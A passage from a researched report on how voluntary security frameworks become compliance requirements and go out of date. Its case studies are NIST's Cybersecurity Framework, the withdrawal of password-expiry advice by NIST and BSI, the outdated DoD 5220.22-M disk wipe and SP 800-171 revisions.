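# How voluntary AI safety frameworks are misread and go out of date when organizations adopt them for compliance

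## Voluntary frameworks and the ways they become compliance requirements

A voluntary framework is published guidance that no one has to follow unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. Such frameworks have existed for decades in computer security but are recent in artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency that develops measurements and standards but has no power to regulate, released an AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and describes it as voluntary (NIST, 2025). Some AI developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, their own policies that specify which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

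Voluntary frameworks tend to become requirements for some organizations. Buyers write them into contracts, insurers ask about them, and legislatures attach legal benefits to them. People then treat a text meant to help them think about risk as a checklist. This section starts with security, where the pattern has a longer record and researchers have measured parts of it. But evidence about security doesn't automatically apply to AI, so each inference from one to the other needs its own argument.

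### Four kinds of document

People use "framework", "standard" and "controls" loosely, but the differences matter later in this report. The Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs* chapter, enacted in 2018 as the Data Protection Act, includes an example of each in its list of documents that a business can follow to gain some protection from lawsuits.

The list includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is a voluntary framework in the sense above. It describes results worth achieving and leaves the means to the reader. The list also includes NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, which are specific safeguards such as scanning systems for vulnerabilities. The ISO/IEC 27000 family, from two international standards organizations, contains management-system standards, which cover how an organization runs its processes. A company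 can meet such a standard while selling an insecure product. The last item is the security rules under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy statute. These rules are law, and they bind a hospital whether or not a customer asks about them.

Whether a document is mandatory can also depend on who is using it. SP 800-53 binds federal agencies through the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) and its 2014 successor, but a private retailer may use the same catalogue or ignore it.

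An author writes the framework, an implementer adopts it, an auditor may check the implementer's work, and a relying party (such as a customer, insurer or court) trusts the claim that the implementer adopted it. Auditors issue two kinds of document that relying parties often confuse. A certificate records an auditor's finding that an organization met a standard. An attestation report, such as the SOC 2 reports common among software suppliers, gives an auditor's opinion on an organization's own description of its controls. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency certifies no one against its Cybersecurity Framework and has no plans for a programme to assess conformity.

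### What the Cybersecurity Framework asks for

President Obama ordered the NIST Cybersecurity Framework in February 2013 for power grids and other critical infrastructure. NIST published the first version a year later, version 1.1 in April 2018 and version 2.0 in February 2024.

The framework centres on a list of outcomes called the Core. In version 2.0, NIST (2024) groups these under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), which are divided into 22 categories and then into subcategories. A typical subcategory reads "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested." The organization decides how often to do this, on what equipment and with what test. NIST warns that the outcomes "are not a checklist of actions to perform".

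An organization uses the Core by writing two profiles. The Current Profile records which outcomes it achieves now, and the Target Profile records the ones it has chosen to aim for. The organization then plans work to close the gap between them. This procedure sets no minimum, so an organization may leave a subcategory out of its target or choose a target that a modest programme will meet.

The tiers are the part of the framework that outsiders misread most easily. They run from Tier 1 (Partial), where an organization handles risk case by case, through Risk Informed and Repeatable to Tier 4 (Adaptive), where it keeps adjusting its practices to experience and new threats. Because the tiers are numbered, they look like a score. NIST's *Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, version 1.1 (2018), warns against that reading: "Tiers do not represent maturity levels." It encourages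 organizations to move to a higher tier when the reduction in risk is worth the cost, but it measures success by whether they achieve their Target Profile, whatever their tier.

Version 2.0 no longer includes that sentence, but the tiers are no easier to compare. NIST (2024) explains in a short guide to using the tiers that an organization's leadership generally picks the tier, and that the organization may rewrite the tier descriptions or substitute its own. Two suppliers that both report Tier 3 may therefore mean different things by it.

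The legal scholar Bryan Choi, in *NIST’s Software Un-Standards* (January 2025), followed a single item of version 1.1 all the way down to see what it required. The item, RS.MI-3, reads "Newly identified vulnerabilities are mitigated or documented as accepted risks." It contains no deadline, and it allows an organization to write a flaw down instead of fixing it. For detail NIST points to other documents, among them three controls in SP 800-53:

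- Under CA-7, the organization monitors metrics that it has defined, at intervals that it has defined.
- Under RA-3, it reviews and updates its risk assessment at a frequency that it has defined.
- Under RA-5, it fixes genuine vulnerabilities within response times that it has defined, following its own assessment of risk.

The organization sets every value itself. If one company gives itself three days to repair a serious flaw and another gives itself three hundred, both can cite RS.MI-3. A company that repairs very little but keeps an orderly register of accepted risks can also cite it, based on the item's wording.

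Choi's example was already out of date when the article appeared. A NIST table tracking the old items shows that version 2.0 withdrew RS.MI-3 and merged it into ID.RA-06, under which an organization chooses, prioritizes, plans, tracks and communicates its responses to risk. The change does not weaken Choi's argument, because the replacement also sets no values and no longer mentions vulnerabilities.

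### The dispute over liability

In American law, a company that lets its customers' data leak may owe damages if it failed to take reasonable care. Software has no clear test for reasonable care, and Choi thinks it is a mistake to treat NIST's frameworks as one just because they carry NIST's name. A standard ordinarily makes a practice uniform, so that an outsider can tell who meets it, but NIST's frameworks allow almost any practice. An organization can adopt one by documenting what it already does, and its tier under the framework has no known relation to how likely its systems are to fail. Following a framework therefore doesn't prove that a company took reasonable care. Choi also doubts that ignoring one proves carelessness, since no clear evidence links doing so to worse outcomes.

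Choi attributes the vagueness to a lack of expert consensus for NIST to publish, rather than to timidity. NIST once tried to write firm software standards for the federal government. It issued 27 in roughly the first decade after a 1965 statute directed it to, and 97 more between 1976 and 1986, but has since withdrawn nearly all of them. The agency invested heavily in the programming language COBOL, but buyers and vendors moved to C. Its attempt to standardize software documentation ended up leaving decisions to the judgement of each project. Standards for encryption and data formats did much better, because an outsider can check whether a component does what it should. Experts did not agree on the larger question of how to build good software.

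Other legal scholars believe there is a consensus, at least in security. Choi quotes William McGeveran, who argued in *The Duty of Data Security* (2019) that the framework and the industry's own standards coexist without conflict because experts broadly agree on the core of the duty. Scott Shackelford, Anne Boustead and Christos Makridis found in 2023 that state laws seemed to be converging on some combination of NIST's framework and a list of controls from the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit. Mueller and Yoo (2025) are also more hopeful than Choi about AI standards, which they call "a vital opportunity" for governance, though not a cure-all.

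The two camps are partly addressing different questions. McGeveran's consensus is about which subjects a security programme should cover, while Choi's complaint is about how much of each is enough. A court could accept both. It could use the framework as evidence of what professionals consider, and so treat a company with no inventory of its systems and no incident plan as careless, but still refuse to accept a completed profile as a defence. Choi's argument is strong against automatic protection for anyone who claims to follow the framework. It is weaker against using the framework as one piece of evidence among several, although the court would still have to decide for itself how much of each subject is enough.

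### From guidance to requirement

NIST does not require anyone to use its Cybersecurity Framework, but others do. NIST acknowledges this in version 2.0, which describes organizations adopting the framework "voluntarily and through governmental policies and mandates". The clearest example of a mandate is Executive Order 13800 of 2017, which required federal agencies to use the framework.

Procurement reaches further, to defence contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information. According to the compliance vendor Fieldguide, they must meet NIST SP 800-171, a related list, through a Pentagon programme called the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, whose Level 2 has 110 requirements. This is voluntary in the thin sense that the contractor agreed to the contract, but a company that depends on defence work has little choice. The government can enforce the requirements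 by cancelling the contract, barring the company from future ones or, in extreme cases, prosecuting under the False Claims Act, but Choi considers these remedies weak.

Private customers do something similar, less formally. NIST acknowledges that some companies require their customers or suppliers to use the framework, and version 2.0 supports the practice. One subcategory calls for organizations to put security requirements into supplier contracts, and another calls for them to investigate suppliers before signing. NIST also suggests sending suppliers a Target Profile that states what the buyer expects. A company that adopts the framework conscientiously therefore passes requirements on to its suppliers. By the time they reach a supplier, those requirements have often been turned into a questionnaire, where a yes or no answer to "Do you test your backups?" leaves little room for the reasoning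 that the profile was supposed to record.

Insurers also use questionnaires. According to SaltyCloud's *NIST CSF Compliance*, underwriters increasingly ask about the framework when a company applies for or renews cyber insurance, and applicants who can show compliance are in a stronger position. SaltyCloud is a vendor with an interest in the subject and gives no figures, so its guide is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is. The guide also lists a less forceful route to adoption through a crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another. The federal health department offers one between the NIST framework and HIPAA, and a hospital working on its legal duties may start using the voluntary framework as well.

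When somebody wants proof, an audit usually follows. This is awkward because an auditor needs something to check against, and the framework sets no minimum. The auditor can use the organization's own target, but then the result depends on how ambitious that target was. Or the auditor can go through the subcategories one by one, which treats the Core as a checklist even though NIST says it isn't one.

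The last route is the safe harbour, a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for those who follow a named framework. Ohio's is the best-known example. A business that suffers a data breach can raise an affirmative defence, which it must prove, against tort claims that the breach came from a failure to use reasonable security controls. The business must have created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms" to the current version of a listed framework. The programme must also aim to protect the information against anticipated threats and unauthorized access, and its scale must suit the business's size and activities, the sensitivity of the data, the cost of security tools and the resources available.

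Companies in Ohio don't have to do any of this, but the statute offers a reward to those that do. It is more carefully drafted than Choi's criticism might suggest, because its tests of purpose and scale apply in addition to the framework. But a court must still decide whether a company conforms to the NIST framework, an idea NIST has been trying to discourage. In version 1.1, NIST explained that phrases like "compliance with the Framework" can be confusing because organizations use the framework in so many ways. If every company sets its own target, courts may rely mostly on the statute's other tests.

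Ohio's statute gives businesses one year from publication to conform to a new version of a listed framework. For version 2.0 of NIST's cybersecurity framework, that meant until 26 February 2025. Lawyers call adopting an outside document by naming it "incorporation by reference". Ohio's reference is dynamic, meaning it follows the current version, while a static reference stays with one fixed version. The statute still uses the title "framework for improving critical infrastructure cybersecurity", which NIST dropped in 2024, but a court would probably read the old title as covering the new version.

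### Three ways it goes wrong

Checklist drift happens when a list of items to tick gradually replaces a framework's aims. The complaint is older than the Cybersecurity Framework. Critics of FISMA, whose views Choi collects, called the law a "paperwork exercise" and found that its approach to risk assessment encouraged a checklist mentality in federal agencies. They also noted that security incidents rose by more than 1,120 percent between fiscal years 2006 and 2014. That increase is weak evidence against the law, because agencies may have become better at noticing and reporting incidents, attackers may have become more active, and there is no comparison with agencies that did without the law. The paperwork charge may well be right, but it rests on commentators' judgement rather than on measurement.

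Revision lag is the time between a practice becoming outdated and implementers ceasing to use it. It includes both the author's delay in revising the framework and the implementers' delay in adopting the revision. NIST released version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework almost six years after version 1.1. NIST says it updates the main document infrequently to give users stability and keeps faster-changing material online. Lag does the most harm when implementers keep using a superseded practice, which is one the author once recommended but has since dropped or forbidden.

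False assurance occurs when a certificate or claim of compliance gives the party relying on it confidence that the evidence doesn't support. An implementer can cause it without doing anything wrong, because it depends on what the relying party believes.

The three problems often occur together, but fixing one may not help with the others. For example, an imaginary company could have checklist drift alone. Its guidance on backups is current and sensible, but staff have reduced it to a yearly screenshot proving that backup files exist, and no one tries to restore anything. The managers know this and make no claims to customers.

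In another version, the staff care a great deal and rehearse a full recovery every month, but they keep the copies on a permanently connected drive, as the old edition of the guidance advised. The author has since withdrawn that advice because ransomware can encrypt a connected drive along with everything else. The company has revision lag but no drift, and it deceives nobody, because it tells anyone who asks that it works from the old edition.

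A customer can misread a company's certificate even if the company thoughtfully followed the current edition of the framework. The certificate may cover only the company's payroll system, with that scope printed on the front, but the customer may still entrust its medical records to a different system at the company.

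## Password expiry after the standards bodies withdrew it

Many organizations make employees choose a new password every few months or every year, a practice called password expiry. NIST and its German counterpart, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), both now advise against it. Researchers surveyed German companies before and after BSI changed its advice, providing a rare measurement of revision lag.

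Organizations had two sensible reasons to make passwords expire. A stolen password stops working once its owner replaces it, and an attacker who needs months to guess a password will fail if it changes sooner. The first reason assumes the attacker can't work out the new password from the old one.

### The 90-day rule and NIST's 2004 guidance

Histories of password expiry usually begin with Bill Burr, a manager at NIST who in 2003 drafted the password appendix to Special Publication 800-63, the agency's guidance on logging in to federal systems. "Much of what I did I now regret," he told the Wall Street Journal in 2017. Reporting on the interview for Fortune in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*, Reilly (2017) wrote that the appendix recommended changing passwords every 90 days. Burr complained that most people respond with small, guessable changes, such as turning Pa55word!1 into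 Pa55word!2, according to extracts in MacDailyNews' *The man who wrote those password rules has a new tip* (2017). He had relied mostly on a white paper from the 1980s, according to Gizmodo.

*Recommendation for Electronic Authentication* (Burr, Polk and Dodson, draft of January 2004) gave designers a calculation in which a password's lifetime was one of several quantities. Its appendix had no 90-day rule. The calculation measured a password's strength in bits of entropy. A password with 30 bits is about as hard to guess as a number picked at random from 2^30 (roughly a billion) possibilities. At the second of four levels of assurance, an attacker who knew only the username could have at most a 1 in 65,536 (2^16) chance of guessing the password online during its life. Dividing 2^30 by 2^16 gives 2^14, so the system could allow 16,384 wrong guesses before the password had to change.

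One of the draft's examples is a system that locks an account for 24 hours after six wrong guesses in a row, which limits an attacker to 2,190 guesses a year. The example assumes a password change every two years, which allows 4,380 guesses, but by the draft's own arithmetic the password could have lasted more than seven years. Another example assumes a change every five years. Neither the draft nor the version that NIST published in June 2004 has a 90-day rule.

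Burr and his co-authors also acknowledged that they had few data on the passwords people choose, and they asked readers to treat their estimates as a very rough rule of thumb. They predicted that people forced to use capitals and symbols would put the capital first and replace "s" with "$". They still credited these composition rules with adding six bits, which would make a password 64 times harder to guess. Organizations could easily adopt the rules without the caveats.

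Expiry was much older than the appendix. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, described it as a staple of computer security for over a quarter of a century. Burr, or the newspaper summarizing him, may have merged NIST's text with what was already common practice. The mistake then spread to people who advise auditors. Fulmer, Walters and Arnold (2019), in *NIST’s New Password Rule Book*, an article in the journal of the auditors' association ISACA, wrote that earlier NIST guidelines had advocated regular resets, citing the newspaper interview. NIST's examples did lend the practice some support by treating periodic changes as normal, but the 90-day figure came from somewhere else.

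### How people replace an expired password

Zhang and colleagues tested password expiry on real accounts from the University of North Carolina, which made people change their central login password every three months. They obtained 51,141 hashes, which are scrambled versions of passwords, from 10,374 closed accounts used between 2004 and 2009. They spent months recovering as many of the original passwords as they could, and kept the 7,752 accounts for which they had at least one password that the user had later replaced.

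The researchers then simulated an attacker who had an old password and wanted a newer one. They listed 534 small edits, such as raising a digit by one, replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol or moving a block of digits from the end to the front. A program applied up to three edits in a row. The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to train it on which sequences to try first, and tested it on the rest. Finding the best order is NP-hard, but an approximate order worked well. With at most two edits in a row, the first 620 of more than 285,000 sequences were enough to break 80% of the accounts that the program could break.

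On average, the program broke 41% of accounts in under three seconds of computing each. This was an offline attack, in which only computing speed limits the number of guesses, for example against a stolen file encrypted with the new password. A live login page usually locks after a few wrong guesses, but a shorter list of 50 edits still broke 17% of accounts with an average of fewer than five guesses. People also tended to repeat the way they changed their passwords. Among accounts whose owners had already made a change of this kind, the offline attack succeeded in 63%.

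Strong passwords gave less protection than one might expect. The researchers ranked accounts by estimated password strength and divided them into fifths. The attack broke 54% of the weakest fifth and 22% of the next weakest, but 40% of the strongest. The researchers suspected, but had not tested, that people who had worked hard on a good password didn't want to do it again three months later.

The sample overrepresents weak passwords because the researchers could include an account only if they had cracked at least one of its passwords. But even if the offline attack had failed on every excluded account, it would still have broken about 31% of all 10,374 accounts. A fairer objection is that the attack failed on most accounts, so expiry does shut out some attackers. The study also had no comparison group of people whose passwords never expired, so it couldn't show whether expiry leads people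 to choose weaker passwords. It did show, at one university with one set of rules, that the benefit of expiry was much smaller than its advocates usually assumed.

### How NIST and BSI changed their wording

British guidance dropped regular password expiry first, in 2015, and the security blog Bentham's Gaze noted that NIST took largely the same approach when it rewrote its guidance in June 2017. The new clause, in *NIST SP 800-63B, Section 5.1.1.2 Memorized Secret Verifiers*, reads "Verifiers SHOULD NOT require memorized secrets to be changed arbitrarily (e.g., periodically)." A verifier is the system that checks a login, and a memorized secret is a password or PIN. The clause also requires a password change when there is evidence of compromise. In its FAQ on *NIST Special Publication 800-63*, NIST explained that periodic changes give a false sense of security because an attacker who has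 an old password can make the same common changes to it as its owner.

In NIST's usage, "should not" discourages a practice and "shall not" forbids it. From 2017 an organization could therefore require quarterly password changes and still claim to follow the guideline, although it was ignoring a recommendation. In 2025 NIST replaced the recommendation with a prohibition, "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", where CSPs are the services that issue login credentials. The prohibition appears in NIST's *Authentication and Authenticator Management*, which covers only people who log in to government information systems over a network. A private company that expires its employees' passwords therefore breaks no rule unless a contract or its own policy commits it to the guideline.

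Hickford (2024), in *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, asked NIST for plainer language. He proposed adding the sentence "Passwords SHALL NOT expire" because many security professionals he had worked with still thought NIST recommended expiry. This is one person's experience, but he was writing seven years after NIST reversed its position. NIST kept the prohibition and did not add his sentence.

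BSI publishes the IT-Grundschutz Compendium, a yearly catalogue of security measures. No law obliges companies to apply it, but they can use it to get certified under ISO 27001, the management-system standard for information security. In the 2019 edition, BSI told companies that passwords "SHOULD be changed at appropriate intervals". From early 2020, the compendium read "Changes based on the passage of time alone SHOULD be avoided." BSI also told companies to install mechanisms to detect compromised passwords, such as a check for simultaneous logins from different places. Under its implementation notes, a company may consider regular changes only if it can't install such mechanisms.

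Counting from the North Carolina study, the standards bodies' part of the revision lag was seven years at NIST and ten at BSI. These figures may overstate how slow the bodies were, since one study at one university is weak evidence for rewriting national guidance, or understate it, since earlier researchers had already reported that people base new passwords on their old ones.

### The surveys of German companies

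*Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) measured what implementers did after BSI's change. Its baseline was a survey of 83 companies from September and October 2019, just before the change, reported in *Please do not use !?_ or your License Plate Number* (Gerlitz, Häring and Smith, 2021). The later paper used the 54 answers comparable with those from its own surveys. The researchers repeated the survey with 52 companies in late 2020, 63 in early 2022 and 80 in January 2023. Each time, they recruited through BSI's newsletter and asked respondents to describe their password policy or paste it in.

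| Survey | Companies | Described some expiry | Described 90-day expiry | Stated that they had no expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 54 | 72.2% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| 2020 | 52 | 52% | 23% | 10% |
| 2022 | 63 | 35% | 13% | 21% |
| 2023 | 80 | 35.0% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

The remaining companies didn't mention expiry or gave no policy. The fall from 2019 to 2023 was statistically significant whether the researchers left out the respondents who hadn't mentioned expiry or counted them as having none. Companies that kept expiry seemed to be moving to longer intervals, but that trend was not statistically significant. One respondent described going from 90 days to a year.

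The paper's headline figure for 2023 is 45%, which combines answers to two questions. In all four surveys, the researchers asked respondents to describe their company's policy, and in 2023, 35% mentioned expiry. That year the researchers also asked directly, on a later page, whether the company forced employees to change passwords after a fixed time, and another 10% of respondents reported expiry that they hadn't mentioned before. The 45% is therefore the better estimate for 2023, but the earlier surveys have no equivalent figure.

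The paper's conclusion nevertheless describes a fall from 72.2% to 45%, which compares answers to different questions. The like-for-like fall is from 72.2% to 35%. Gerlitz and colleagues think respondents probably forgot to mention expiry at a similar rate in earlier years. In 2023, about 27% of those who had described a policy without mentioning expiry turned out to have it. If the same share applied in 2019, the true figure fell from about 78% that year to 45%. On either comparison, expiry became much less common within about three years, but a large minority of companies kept it.

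Most of the change had happened by early 2022. The identical figures for 2022 and 2023 might mean that the companies willing to drop expiry had already done so, but the surveys are too small to settle this. Even if the respondents were a random sample, each year's figure would have a margin of error of ten to fourteen percentage points.

The respondents were readers of BSI's newsletter who volunteered for a survey about passwords, not a random sample. They were probably better informed than most, which suggests that expiry was more common among German companies in general. The researchers point out that the bias could also run the other way, since people very keen on security may keep every measure they can. Respondents reported on their own companies, and nobody checked the systems. The surveys also didn't follow the same companies from year to year. Companies with at least 1,000 employees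 made up 46% of the sample in 2019 but 29% in 2023. That shift probably doesn't explain the fall in expiry, because the researchers found no significant link between company size and expiry in 2023.

### Why companies kept it

In 2023, 36 respondents explained why their company still had password expiry. Security was the most common reason, given by 17, and about half of those said only things like "gives some security". Others had specific worries, such as employees reusing their work password on a website that later leaks it.

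That worry is reasonable, and expiry can stop attackers who try only the exact password from a leak. It is less effective against attackers who try variations of it, as the North Carolina study showed. Gerlitz and colleagues also cite a study by the security company Agari in which attackers used half of the compromised credentials within twelve hours. A password that changes every 90 days is usually still valid then.

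Outside pressure was a less common reason. Five respondents cited official requirements, including the payment card industry's security standard and rules for handling classified data, and three cited customers or their contracts. One company was trying to drop expiry, but its respondent wrote, "The auditor still has to be convinced." Four respondents blamed their own management or internal policies, and in one company the chief executive insisted on expiry against the security department's advice.

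Some people didn't know the advice had changed. One respondent in 2023 believed BSI still recommended expiry, and 23% of that year's sample considered regular password changes best practice. In the 2020 survey, eight months after the change, a quarter of respondents had not heard of it, even though they had all come to the survey through BSI's own newsletter.

These answers suggest that compliance only partly explains why outdated practices persist. Some companies kept password expiry because of customers, regulators or auditors, but respondents cited a belief in its security value about twice as often as official and customer requirements combined. That belief may itself come from compliance, if decades of audits taught people that a secure company expires its passwords, but the survey can't show whether this happened.

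### When expiry still follows the guidance

A company that expires passwords may still be following current guidance, because BSI makes an exception for companies that can't detect compromised accounts. The survey gives a rough estimate of how many this might cover. In 2023, 20 of the 33 companies that expired passwords and gave a usable answer about detection had no technical check for compromised accounts.

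The 13 companies, 16% of the full sample of 80, appear to have kept expiry without qualifying for the exception. The 20 are harder to judge, because the exception is for companies that can't install detection, and some of the 20 may simply not have bothered to. Only four respondents said they used expiry because they had no alternative. The share of companies clearly behind BSI's guidance was therefore at least 16% and probably higher, but 45% is an overestimate.

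The exception exists because an organization without scheduled resets needs the tools and staff to notice a compromised account quickly, as Fulmer and colleagues had warned in 2019. Many German companies had neither. Respondents without technical checks blamed a lack of time, money or staff, organizational obstacles, or not knowing of a workable method. One reported a conflict with the works council, which represents employees. BSI's notes gave them little help, suggesting that they examine log files for unusual access and mentioning in general terms that special products exist. An administrator can delete the expiry rule in a few minutes, but the revised guidance also called for a detection system.

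### Rules that still ask for periodic changes

Companies that take payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) under their contracts. Requirement 8.3.9 in version 4 still calls for a password change every 90 days, but only where a password is the sole means of logging in. Even then, a company may instead analyse the security of its accounts continuously and adjust access automatically. A shop whose staff log in with a password and a code from a phone therefore does not have to make them change passwords every 90 days under this requirement. Version 3.2.1 offered no such choice and was still valid when the German respondents answered in January 2023, so those who blamed the card industry had a better case then than they would today.

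NIST's own publications are less consistent on password expiry. Control IA-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue that binds federal agencies, covers authenticators, which include passwords, security tokens and other means of logging in. Revision 4 required organizations to set and enforce a maximum lifetime for passwords. Revision 5, from 2020, dropped that item from its password rules, but the general part of the control still requires organizations to change or refresh authenticators after a period they define or when certain events occur.

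An agency can satisfy both NIST documents by requiring password changes only after defined events, such as a suspected breach, and keeping fixed periods for other authenticators. But someone who works from SP 800-53 alone will find a blank for a time period and may well enter "90 days" for passwords, which the 2025 guideline forbids for the systems it covers. An auditor using the same list may ask why no period was entered.

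NIST and BSI also disagree with each other. Under BSI's notes, a German company that can't detect compromised accounts may fall back on expiry, while NIST's prohibition has no such exception. They differ on composition rules too. BSI's notes suggest, as one option, passwords of 8 to 12 characters drawn from four character types, but NIST now forbids requiring a mix of types. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that a person who would have chosen "password" is likely to respond to such a rule with "Password1!", and that breached databases have shown the rules to help less than experts once thought. A multinational that wants a single password policy can avoid the conflict over expiry by investing in detection. It can follow NIST on composition and adopt BSI's other suggestions, such as checking new passwords against lists of leaked ones, but it may then have to explain that choice to a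 German auditor.

### What vendors attribute to NIST

Companies often learn about these rules from businesses that sell security products, and some of those businesses get them wrong. Hoop.dev's *NIST 800-53 Password Rotation Policies*, an undated page still online in 2026, says that "password rotation policies are not optional" under NIST 800-53. It says that control IA-5 requires a maximum password lifetime, which organizations typically set between 60 and 120 days. This resembles the withdrawn revision 4 of the control, and the page never mentions the guideline in which NIST first advised against periodic changes and later prohibited them. The company offers to automate the rotation. The page ends with an offer to supply a search-keyword strategy, apparently left behind by the language model that drafted it, so it seems unlikely that anyone checked the page against NIST's documents.

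A 2026 page from Avatier, which sells password management, makes a subtler error. It criticizes corporate policies for citing outdated guidance, but quotes NIST's "SHOULD NOT require" as the current rule, a year after NIST replaced it with a prohibition. Other vendors, such as Netwrix in its *NIST password guidelines*, give the 2025 rule correctly. A handful of pages can't show how common the mistakes are, but a company that relies on an inaccurate one could wrongly conclude that NIST supports a practice it forbids.

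Some defences of rotation don't rest on a misreading. In TechRadar's *Navigating NIST's updated password rotation guidelines*, the chief executive of the password-manager company Keeper Security reports NIST's position accurately and argues that software should still rotate the passwords of privileged accounts, which can reach sensitive systems. His company sells password software, but the distinction is sound. The North Carolina attack worked because people create new passwords by editing their old ones. If software replaces a password with a random string, an attacker who stole the old password can't use it to guess the new one.

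## Contracts and regulations that keep an older version in use

Many German companies kept password expiry because they still believed in it, not because anyone required it. Other outdated security practices also survive by habit, but some survive because a contract or regulation names an old version of a document. People can drop a habit as soon as they learn better, but a contract or regulation may require them to keep following the old version even when they know that the author has replaced it.

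People still use the disk-wiping method called "DoD 5220.22-M" out of habit. An older version of NIST SP 800-171, the list of security requirements for defence contractors, remains in use for legal reasons.

### The three-pass disk wipe

Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where the file is, so someone who buys the used disk may be able to recover the contents. Overwriting replaces the contents. In January 1995, the US Defense Department published DoD 5220.22-M, a manual for contractors that hold classified information. It included a table of ways to erase each kind of storage device.

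One method overwrote hard disks in three passes. The first pass wrote the same character, such as 00110101, to every location the computer could address. The second wrote its complement, 11001010, so that every bit had held both a 0 and a 1. The third wrote a random character, and the software then read the disk to verify the result. The manual did not approve this method for Top Secret information. One pass with a single character was enough if the disk was staying somewhere with suitable protection.

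Companies that sold wiping software spread and altered the method. The Starman's *Where did the so-called 7-pass DoD 5220.22-M Wipe Standard originate?*, a page on a hobbyist website, compares the manual with the documentation for GDisk, a Symantec program with a "/dod" option. The documentation describes the department's method correctly, but GDisk repeats the whole cycle six times. Other programs used seven passes. The Starman found no basis for either number in the department's documents. GDisk also used the two bit patterns above, which a 1991 government guide had given only as an example. Many programs left out the verification that the manual required.

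### When the department dropped the method

The table was already gone from the edition of the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (1995) that includes changes up to February 2001. Paragraph 8-301 of that edition leaves instructions on erasing to the agency that approves the contractor's computers. The 2006 manual cancelled the 1995 one and kept that arrangement. Vendors often date the table's removal to 2006. Blancco, which sells erasure software, gives February 2006 in *Moving Beyond DoD 5220.22* (2025).

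The Defense Security Service (DSS), which supervised contractors for the department, kept approving overwriting for several more years, until 28 June 2007. DSS explained in a letter to contractors, *ISL 2007-01* (2007), that no overwriting product had gone through the government's evaluation scheme. From then on, contractors could not use overwriting to release a classified hard drive from its controls, though they could still overwrite a drive before reusing it under suitable protection. DSS did not claim that anyone had recovered data from an overwritten disk.

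The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) later turned the manual into a federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, which took effect on 24 February 2021. In the July 2026 text of the eCFR's *Safeguarding classified information*, the part on destroying classified material gives no overwriting pattern and refers contractors to another regulation and to the National Security Agency (NSA). The department has kept its own inspection checklist current. The December 2025 version, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Material Destruction* (2025), cites Part 117, NSA's manual and NIST SP 800-88, a guide to erasing storage media.

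### Why people still ask for it

Companies still use the name to sell software. KillDisk's *DoD 5220.22-M*, an undated product page, says the department "recommends" the three passes. Defense One's *DOD sets standards to overwrite classified data* (2010) accurately reported that the department's programme did not authorize overwriting to release hardware for use at a lower classification, but its headline could leave the wrong impression.

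*Moving Beyond the DoD 5220.22-M “Standard”*, by DestructData, another company in the business, calls the method's popularity "more of a marketing phenomenon" than a result of official policy. That fits the record since 2007. But DestructData is wrong to add that the department never meant the method for classified data, because the 1995 table approved it for disks holding classified information below Top Secret.

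There is less evidence about buyers. All Green Recycling, which disposes of old equipment, reports that many companies still request the method by name when they invite bids. This is one vendor's impression, so it can't show how common the practice is.

When a buyer writes "DoD 5220.22-M" into a contract, a habit becomes a legal duty, but it is unclear what the duty requires. The supplier could read it as three overwriting passes, as the seven passes in some software, or as the manual's later editions, which give no overwriting pattern. The buyer therefore can't learn much about what the supplier did from a certificate that cites the manual, unless it also lists the steps.

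### Why overwriting can miss data on solid-state drives

On a magnetic disk, the extra passes mostly waste time. A 20-terabyte disk that writes 250 megabytes a second needs about 22 hours for one pass. Three passes and a check at the same speed take more than three and a half days.

The method can leave data behind on a solid-state drive. These drives store data in flash memory, which they can't overwrite in place. When the computer sends new data to an address, the drive usually writes it to a fresh block of memory and points the address there. The old block keeps its contents until the drive erases it. Drives also hold spare memory that the computer can't address, and they take worn blocks out of service, sometimes with data still in them.

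A program can therefore overwrite every address three times and still miss old data. The verification step won't reveal the problem, because the drive returns the new data for each address. The user gets a record of a successful wipe, but someone who removes the memory chips might recover the old data.

Guidance on erasing hard disks has a smaller version of this problem. The 1991 guide quoted by The Starman warned that parts of a disk could become unusable and still hold sensitive data that software could no longer overwrite. It advised owners to demagnetize or destroy such disks. People who copied the three overwriting passes from government documents tended to leave this warning out.

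NIST published SP 800-88 in 2006 and revised it in 2014 and again in September 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *CMMC Media Sanitization Methods for NIST 800-88* (2025). It doesn't prescribe one pattern for every device. An organization considers how sensitive the data are and whether the device will leave its control, and then chooses among three levels:

- Clearing protects against ordinary recovery tools, for example by overwriting a magnetic disk once.
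- Purging protects against laboratory techniques as well. Many solid-state drives have a built-in command for this, which erases all their memory blocks or destroys the key to data that the drive has encrypted.
- Destroying makes the device itself unusable.

IEEE 2883, a standard from an engineers' association, gives the technical methods for erasing data from each type of storage device. The 2025 revision of NIST's SP 800-88 leaves most of this detail to IEEE 2883 and similar standards, so NIST doesn't have to revise its general guidance whenever drives change.

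Federal rules on sensitive but unclassified government information already refer to the newer guidance. According to Secureframe, a compliance vendor, an organization must use any destruction method required by the law governing that type of information. Otherwise, it may follow SP 800-88 or use a method approved for classified information. These rules don't require the three-pass wipe.

### How SP 800-171 stayed at Revision 2

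NIST published Revision 3 of SP 800-171 in May 2024 and withdrew Revision 2. The US Department of Defense's standard clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to follow the version in effect when the department invites bids. A contractor would therefore normally have had to follow Revision 3 in its next contract.

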